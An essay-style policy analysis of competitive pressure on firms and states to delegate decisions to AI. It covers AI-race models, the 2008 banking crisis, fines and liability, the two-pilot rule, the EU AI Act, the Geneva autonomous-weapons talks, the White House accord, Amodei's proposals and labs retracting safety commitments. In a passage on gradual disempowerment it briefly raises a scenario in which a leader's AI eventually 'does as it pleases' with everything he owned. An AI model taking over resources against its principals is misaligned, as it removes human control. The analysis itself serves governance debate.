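A company could in principle buy a claim that pays out if AI causes a disaster. An insurer could sell one that covers a failure at a single hospital, but a worldwide disaster would probably bankrupt the seller too. The market for claims on the most serious harms is therefore incomplete and likely to stay so. As a result, De Long and colleagues' assumption of fixed prices, which is a weakness in a model of the stock market, may describe companies fairly well. A firm that underestimates the danger of delegation gains from using software, and its wiser rivals can't profit from its mistake before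 a disaster happens.

Selection among firms can also favor those that keep money in reserve. Blume and Easley's survey describes a 1999 result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner that firms which maximize expected profit don't maximize their chance of survival, because they pay their owners money that could have carried them through a run of losses. If the harm from delegation comes as a series of moderate losses, a cautious firm with large reserves might therefore outlast a delegating one that has paid out everything.

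### Models of an AI race

Researchers have also modeled competition between developers that can save time by skipping safety work. These models concern unsafe development rather than delegation, but the trade-off is similar. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), pairs of teams race through a series of steps toward a large prize, sharing smaller earnings along the way. Safe teams pay a cost at each step. Unsafe teams avoid the cost and move faster, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out all their earnings. Teams then tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more.

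In a short race, the final prize is almost all that matters. Suppose unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast and the prize is 100. Two safe teams get 50 each on average, and a safe team racing an unsafe one gets nothing. Han and colleagues measure earnings per unit of time, so speed raises an unsafe team's score by half, to 150 against a safe team and 75 against another unsafe one, before allowing for setbacks.

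Each team scores 50 if all are safe, and 75 reduced by the risk of a setback if all are unsafe, so teams do better if all are safe once that risk passes 33%. For safety to spread by imitation, safe teams have to do better on average when they meet both kinds of rival equally often. Their total of 50 has to beat the unsafe teams' 225 reduced by the risk, which happens only when the risk passes 78%. Between 33% and 78%, teams end up unsafe although all of them would be better off if all were safe. With five teams in each race instead of two, the upper limit rises to 94%, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the safe ones.

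Below 33%, unsafe development is best for the teams both individually and as a group, so there is no reason within the model to restrain it. That conclusion holds only if the model includes all the damage.

Safe teams do much better in a long race, where the final prize is so distant that earnings along the way matter more. With typical values in the model, teams that are always safe beat unsafe teams only if the risk is above 64%, but teams that start safe and then copy their rival's last move win once it passes 25%, even though nobody enforces safety. An unsafe team can exploit a copying team only once, and two copying teams stay safe together.

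Han and colleagues also consider a case where a setback hurts the safe team as much as the unsafe one. In the long race, this doubles the risk above which the copying teams win, from 25% to 50%. They can still win because races between two safe teams never have a setback. If a setback in one race hurt the teams in every other race equally, the risk would cancel out, as it does with a shared harm, and unsafe teams would win however high the risk was.

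In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran a similar race with 338 people. Players in each pair chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, and nine on average, with a prize of 100 for whoever was ahead at the end. Unsafe choices earned more in every round and gave faster progress, but they also raised the winner's chance of losing everything, up to a limit of 10%, 60% or 90%. The table gives the average earnings of a player who makes the same choice in every round.

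| Highest risk | Safe, rival safe | Unsafe, rival safe | Safe, rival unsafe | Unsafe, rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

When the limit is 60% or 90%, a player does best by matching the rival's choice, so his own choice depends on what he expects the rival to do. In Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model of the game, the most common type of player at 10% is always unsafe. At 60%, the most common type starts unsafe and then copies the rival. The most common type starts safe only at 90%.

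Participants often chose unsafe development even at 90% risk, and their choices at 60% and 90% did not differ significantly. They were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so or if they had fallen behind. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these two patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, so the evidence for them is weaker. Each player's risk also fell only on that player, so the experiment can't show how people treat harm to others.

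*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models playing the same game differed in how they responded to risk and rivals. Some could recite the rules but not keep track of the score, and rewording the game could change their choices. If many companies let the same model decide how much risk to take, they might make the same mistake at once.

Other models include harms that fall on everyone. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though they would expect success to leave them worse off. Because they know the danger, this is another example of the incentive route.

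In most of these models, strategies spread by imitation. If leaders acted on the warnings, an unsafe strategy could spread only through the growth of teams that already used it, probably much more slowly than in the models.

### Lenders before 2008

In the American mortgage boom of the mid-2000s, a risky practice was profitable for years and then failed everywhere at once. Some lenders offered "option" mortgages, which let borrowers pay less than the interest due, so that the debt grew. John Stumpf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that his bank lost revenue and business by refusing to offer them. For several years, that caution brought the bank no visible benefit.

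House prices then fell across the country, and loans that had looked like thousands of separate risks went bad together. Washington Mutual, a large seller of option mortgages, became the biggest bank failure in American history in September 2008, and JPMorgan Chase bought its business. Wachovia had bought another big option lender, Golden West, in 2006. Two years later the loans had brought Wachovia close to collapse, and Wells Fargo, which had turned down such loans, bought it.

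Broader evidence also suggests that cautious banks did better in the end. In *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012), Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz found that large banks around the world that did better in the crisis had borrowed less and had earned lower returns just before it. In *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?* (2018), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and Stulz studied American banks from 1973 to 2014. The quarter whose lending had grown fastest over three years had much worse share returns over the next three than the quarter whose lending had grown slowest. Bad loans usually show up within a few years, so selection had a fair chance to favor cautious banks.

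It still did not get rid of the practice. The same three economists found in *This Time Is the Same* (2012) that banks whose shares did badly in the crisis of 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt, did badly again in 2007 and 2008 and were more likely to fail. Nine years after the first crisis, those banks had neither disappeared nor learned to avoid heavy losses in the next one.

A crisis ruins fewer firms than one might expect. About 465 of roughly 8,500 American banks failed between 2008 and 2012, and governments rescued many of the largest. Of the five big independent investment banks on Wall Street, Lehman Brothers went bankrupt and rivals bought Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley survived with public support. Rescues protect the economy, but they also reduce the advantage that cautious banks would have gained when less cautious rivals failed.

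This case is harder to apply to leaders who heed warnings, because most of the bankers probably didn't see the crash coming. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong checked how managers who packaged mortgages into securities had invested their own money, and found that as a group they had not avoided buying houses at the top of the market. The boom may have promoted people who were already optimistic, as De Long and colleagues' model would predict, or it may have made everyone optimistic.

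Much of the damage from the 2008 financial crisis was a shared harm. The United States lost more than eight million jobs, mostly at firms that had never made a mortgage loan. Cautious banks also had to lend in the recession, and some lost their advantage by buying reckless ones. Lloyds TSB, a British bank known for dull, careful banking, agreed in September 2008 to take over HBOS, a failing mortgage lender. The losses it took on were so large that the British government ended up owning about 43% of the combined bank.

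## Whether informed leaders can change what is rewarded

Leaders who heed a warning about AI delegation may only shrink their own organization's share of its industry if they refuse to delegate. They can also ask for a law or treaty, which can change which organizations grow, including those whose leaders never believed the warning. Bank directors had a similar option before the 2008 crisis. Lending carefully could not keep their bank out of the crisis, because much of the damage came from other banks' loans, but they could have asked for stricter rules on every lender.

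### When a rule outweighs the growth gap

Suppose a government bans a kind of delegation that makes a company grow faster by a fraction g of its size each year. Inspectors catch a violator with probability q a year and fine it a fraction F of its size. Breaking the ban stops paying when the expected penalty is larger than the gain:

$$qF > g$$

With a growth gap of ten percentage points and a one-in-five chance of detection, a fine must exceed half of the company's size to make a violation unprofitable. The table gives the break-even fine for other cases.

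| Growth gap | Inspectors catch every violator each year | They catch one in five | They catch one in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2% of its size | 10% | 40% |
| 10 points | 10% | 50% | More than the whole company |
| 50 points | 50% | More than the whole company | More than the whole company |

A fine can't exceed what a company has, so with a ten-point gap no fine is large enough to deter violations if inspectors catch fewer than one violator in ten.

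An executive who weighs costs against gains would obey a rule that meets this condition. Fines also affect companies whose executives never make that calculation. If delegating firms grow 15% a year and cautious ones 5%, and fines cost one delegating firm in five half its starting size each year, delegating firms as a group grow only 5%. Their share of the economy stops rising even if all their leaders still think the ban is foolish. This works only if the fine shrinks the company. If the owner pays it out of dividends she would otherwise have spent, the company grows as fast as before.

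Liability law can make the firms that cause a shared harm pay for it. In the earlier example, every firm loses a percentage of its business equal to a fifth of delegating firms' share of the economy. If courts made delegating firms pay for all the damage, each would owe 20% of its size a year, and its ten-point lead would become a ten-point disadvantage. But courts often can't trace damage to the firm that caused it. A patient with a drug-resistant infection can't show which hospital's software caused the resistance. A company also can't fully pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, so liability is weakest against the largest harms.

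The American nuclear industry has partly solved this problem. Under the Price-Anderson Act, as Congress amended it in 1975, if a reactor accident costs more than the owner's insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to help pay. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the owners set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how they pressed badly run plants to improve. Careful owners had a reason to police careless ones because they would share the cost of an accident. However, there were only a few dozen owners, and reactors are very hard to hide.

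Governments can also reward caution through what they buy. The Pentagon did the opposite when it shut out Anthropic for setting limits on military use, but a ministry with different leaders could require such limits from every supplier.

### Whether a few leaders could agree

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that the people able to make such rules would want to make them once truthful AI advisers had warned them. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies can deal with each other directly. Because they have to do this repeatedly, a leader who breaks an agreement can expect the others to stop keeping it.

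Repeated dealings help more the sooner cheating is discovered. Imagine that two leaders have agreed to limit delegation. Compared with keeping the agreement, a leader who cheats gains 10 a year until the other notices and loses 10 a year from then on. If he cares 90% as much about each year as about the one before, he does better to keep the agreement even if he could hide his cheating for six years. If he cares only 70% as much, perhaps because he faces an election, he does better to cheat if he could hide it for two years. The threat of losing the other leader's cooperation fails altogether if undetected cheating puts him so far ahead that he no longer needs it, which is a real possibility if the delegation speeds up AI research.

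One of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* raised another difficulty in an online discussion of Davidson's argument. There is no obviously correct way to divide the gains from cooperation. A country that leads in AI would want to freeze delegation at today's level, while one that is behind would want to catch up first. The same researcher imagined a leader who knowingly accepts a deal in which he is rich and powerful for a hundred years, and then his AI does as it pleases with everything he owned. If enough people took such deals, others would also have to seek power in the short term to keep any influence over the long term.

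Kulveit and colleagues reply more broadly that the competition also affects governments and voters. Companies that grow by delegating to AI spend more on lobbying and pay a growing share of a state's taxes. Their systems write more of what voters read and may help officials draft laws. Each of these changes makes it harder to pass a limit on delegation, and without a limit the companies grow further. A state may therefore lose the ability to change what markets reward at about the time its leaders decide to use it.

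Kulveit uses Britain's tax office as an example of formal power outlasting real power. The office descends from thirteenth-century customs collectors and still collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer has a say in how much it collects or who spends it. A critic replied that British kings lost their powers through events people noticed, such as the execution of Charles I and Parliament's replacement of James II. If the comparison holds for AI, people would see at least some of the change coming and fight over it.

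Davidson accepted that ordinary competition could make a culture friendlier to handing decisions to AI, but he didn't see why the links between economy, state and culture should only be harmful. People start with most of the money and all of the votes, and could use each to protect the other.

Whether informed leaders can change what is rewarded probably depends on how much time they have. With a growth gap of 0.10, delegating companies take about 24 years to go from 1% of the economy to 10%, which gives legislators several elections to act. With a gap of 0.50, they take five years. American voters were still pressing for more rules, at least in November 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, who thinks the midterm elections sent the message that voters are "unhappy about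 AI".

### Informed companies that automate too much

Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that companies may need a rule even to protect their own profits. In their model, every company can see exactly what automation will do to its market. A company that replaces a worker with AI saves on wages, but the worker then buys less. The company keeps the whole saving and bears only a fraction of the lost sales, because the rest falls on its competitors.

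For example, a worker earns $100 a day, and an AI system can do the job for $30, so the company saves $70. The worker makes up 30% of the lost income elsewhere. Half of the other $70 would have gone on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. Each further job is harder to automate than the last, so companies stop at some point. With N equal companies, the share of jobs that each one automates, and the share that would maximize their combined profit, are

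$$\alpha_{\text{each}} = \frac{s-\ell/N}{k} \qquad\qquad \alpha_{\text{joint}} = \frac{s-\ell}{k}$$

Here s is the saving of $70, ℓ is the lost sales of $35, and k measures how quickly the difficulty of automating rises. The table sets k at $100.

| Companies in the industry | Jobs each company automates | Best share for all of them together | Tax per automated job that closes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
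| 1 | 35% | 35% | None |
| 2 | 52.5% | 35% | $17.50 a day |
| 10 | 66.5% | 35% | $31.50 a day |
| Very many | 70% | 35% | $35 a day |

More competition makes the problem worse. With ten companies, automation adds only about a fifth as much profit as it would if they all stopped at 35% automation, and with very many companies it adds nothing. Each company knows this, but 66.5% automation is its most profitable choice whatever the other nine do. AI that also produces more than a worker doesn't help, because each company automates still further to win market share, and the gains cancel out when all its rivals do the same.

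Voluntary agreements also fail in the model. If five of the ten companies formed a pact to maximize their combined profit, they would cut automation to 52.5%. The five outside the pact would gain two and a half times as much from it as the members, and any member could do better by leaving. Companies also can't easily check how much of its work a rival has automated.

Falk and Tsoukalas compare several remedies. A tax on profits doesn't change a company's best choice, because it takes the same percentage whatever the company does. Neither does a universal basic income, because it raises sales by the same amount however much the company automates. Retraining displaced workers, or giving workers a share of profits, narrows the difference but doesn't close it. Only a tax on each automated job, equal to the sales that rivals lose because of it, brings automation down to 35%. A tax office can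 demand payroll and purchasing records that a rival would never see. Even an imprecise tax would help.

All this describes the incentive route, since every company sees the danger and automates anyway. The only harm considered is lost sales. If displaced workers move into better-paid jobs, the result reverses and companies automate too little. Past displacement has mostly left workers worse off, as Falk and Tsoukalas note, but that may not hold everywhere.

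A tax on automated jobs would also miss much delegation. An insurer that kept all its staff and let software approve claims would owe nothing. To discourage that, a legislature would have to tax decisions that no person approved, which are harder to count than jobs.

### Whom the rules cover

Governments and companies have already tried or proposed several limits on automation. These limits differ in whom they cover, how violations are discovered and what a violator gains.

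| Rule or proposal | Whom it covers | How a breach comes to light | What a violator gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pilots in an airliner | Airlines that fly large passenger aircraft | Crew records, air traffic control, staff | The cost of one pilot |
| EU human-oversight duties | Sellers and users of high-risk AI in the EU, but not armed forces | National inspectors, system logs, complaints | The cost of trained overseers |
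| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | No agreed inspections | More hits when the enemy jams radio links |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Auditors whom the companies hire | Time and money, with no legal penalty |
| Amodei's proposed legislation | Developers of the most advanced models | Outside evaluators who work inside the companies | An earlier start on the next model |

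### Two pilots

The two-pilot rule for airliners is a lasting limit on automation. Cockpits also used to carry a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer, until equipment took over their work. In 1981 a US presidential task force accepted that new jets could fly safely without the engineer. Regulators have since refused to go below two pilots, although autopilots do most of the flying.

Manufacturers hoped to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study, and the researchers reported in 2025 that they could not show that, with today's cockpits, this would be as safe as having two pilots on duty. A lone pilot might fall ill or doze off without anybody noticing, and has no colleague to catch mistakes. The sleeping pilot also needs time to wake up fully before taking over.

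The penalty condition helps explain why the two-pilot rule has held. If an airline flew a jet with one pilot, its own staff would soon find out, and it could lose its license and its whole business. If the second pilot accounts for 3% of the airline's costs, the expected penalty is about thirty times the gain. Competitors on the same route face the same rule, and pilots' unions defend it.

The rule sets a minimum number of people in the cockpit, though, and doesn't limit what software decides. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed its collision-avoidance system and the other followed an air traffic controller. International rules now require pilots to follow the system even when a controller tells them otherwise. In such an emergency, the two pilots carry out the software's decision, with good reason, because the system is faster and usually better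 informed.

### Human oversight in European law

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closest to a general limit on delegation. Companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, must design them so that a person can understand, override and stop them. Organizations that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them.

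Few of these duties require a person to approve each decision. A lender could let software refuse loans while an employee watches and can step in, which counts as delegation in the sense used here. The law also exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes, so it does not limit competition between armies.

The fines are small next to a large growth gap. A company that neglects its oversight duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. If neglect added ten percentage points to a large company's yearly growth, the fine wouldn't cancel the gain even if inspectors caught the company every year. If it added half a point, they would have to catch the company about once every six years for the fines to do so. Authorities can also order a company to stop using a system, which may worry it more than a fine.

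The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. This was partly because technical standards weren't ready. The European Commission had also presented the change as a way to make European companies more competitive, so international competition seems to have contributed to the delay.

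### The talks in Geneva

Governments met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. They met under a UN convention that works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding treaty, about three quarters of the parties (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting.

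At UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russia still objected after an all-night session, and governments settled for a mandate to develop rules by consensus. Those rules may not be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Because the rules require consensus, the states that expect to gain most from the weapons can veto them.

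Even a binding treaty would have trouble meeting the penalty condition. Software controls whether a drone picks its own target, and the wreckage or a video of the strike may not show whether a person approved it. Inspectors would probably catch few violations, and no world government exists to punish the violators.

In 1995 members of the same convention successfully banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had used them widely. Armies gave up little, because ordinary weapons did the same job, and nobody could easily have hidden large numbers of blinded soldiers. Armies would give up more by forgoing autonomous drones, and violations of a ban would be easier to hide.

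Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as opponents of antipersonnel mines did in 1997. Most countries joined the mine treaty, but Russia, China and the United States stayed out. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave, citing the threat from Russia. They had kept their promise while war seemed unlikely, much as Japan's rulers could neglect guns while no rival threatened them. If the country that members fear most stays out of a treaty, the treaty seems to hold only until they expect to fight.

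### An accord without penalties

The US companies that build the most capable AI have accepted oversight but no enforceable duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary.

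*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. Auditors could make breaches much more likely to be detected, but detection does little to deter them if the penalty is close to zero. A company might lose customers after a bad audit, or Congress might pass a law in response. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering making the accord legally binding, which could provide a penalty.

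It also matters who chooses and pays the auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had their work checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Random assignment would be harder with AI, because few organizations have the skill to audit a leading laboratory.

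### Leaders who ask for rules

Some of the people who take the warnings most seriously work at AI companies. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Automated development is a form of delegation, because AI systems do more of the research that produces the next system.

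Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar appeal in September. His reason, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), was that AI's growing ability to build its successors had sped up progress drastically since the summer. He proposed three steps. Anthropic would take the first alone, by giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, though the agreement may need government support to be legal. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

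The difference between these steps fits the penalty condition. A company probably loses little growth by letting in evaluators, so it can go first. It loses far more by slowing its own research, so its leader wants the others to slow down too.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out what a law might contain. He rejects stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. As Stanton describes the proposals, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors,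 and the law would moderate the pace of the whole industry.

Blocking training is a much heavier penalty than a fine, because it takes away what the violator was trying to gain. Evaluators inside the company would also be likely to detect violations. The law would not reach Chinese laboratories, so Amodei would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and block remote access to data centers. These controls narrow the growth gap by slowing rivals that the law can't cover.

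Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused his company of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. That suspicion is reasonable for the proposals on testing and evaluators, because their costs weigh more on small companies. It fits the waiting period less well, because a wait for unusually capable models would affect the leading company first.

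Whether Washington will regulate AI is uncertain. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, told Stanton that the new Democratic Congress would try to regulate AI but that the Trump administration would veto anything it passed. Parthasarathy thought some Republicans might cooperate.

### Promises that companies took back

Amodei argues for a law on the grounds that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to put the public at risk. Several laboratories have already loosened promises they made unilaterally, citing their rivals as a reason.

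Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms, but it removed the promise in February 2025. Google DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis and senior Google executive James Manyika cited global competition for leadership in AI as one reason for the new principles. Two months later OpenAI revised its safety framework and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a 2023 commitment to stop training more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

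No rival had driven any of these companies out of business. Their leaders changed course while the companies were growing quickly, so these are examples of the incentive route. They support Falk and Tsoukalas's pessimism about voluntary restraint more than they support any claim about selection.

Anthropic has nevertheless gone back to some restraint on its own. Stanton reports that it now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research aimed at improving later models. It also moved the start of its next training run from November to January to improve security and alignment. That postponement is a one-time delay, but the 14-day wait recurs with every model. If new models came every three months and the wait held up all work on the next one, it would slow Anthropic by about 13%. On the same assumptions, the wait that Amodei wants the law to impose, perhaps 60 to 90 days,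 would slow a company by 40% to 50%. It is much easier to see why he would want that wait to apply to everybody.

Amodei also thinks one company's caution can change the rewards other companies receive. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes in his second essay that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. He calls this a "race to the top". If skilled researchers prefer careful employers, caution attracts talent as well as taking time, and the growth gap shrinks or even reverses.

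His evidence is his account of his own company. Other companies may copy the practices that candidates like without copying the ones that slow research. The effect depends on a few thousand people whom every laboratory wants to hire and who understand what they are choosing between. Laboratories may need these people less as AI takes over more of the research, and a cautious insurer can't expect its claims staff to have the same influence.

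Amodei's legislation would cover the companies that build the most advanced models, but not most of their customers. A supermarket chain that let a thoroughly tested model do all its purchasing would break none of the proposed rules, and its cautious competitors would still have to match its prices.
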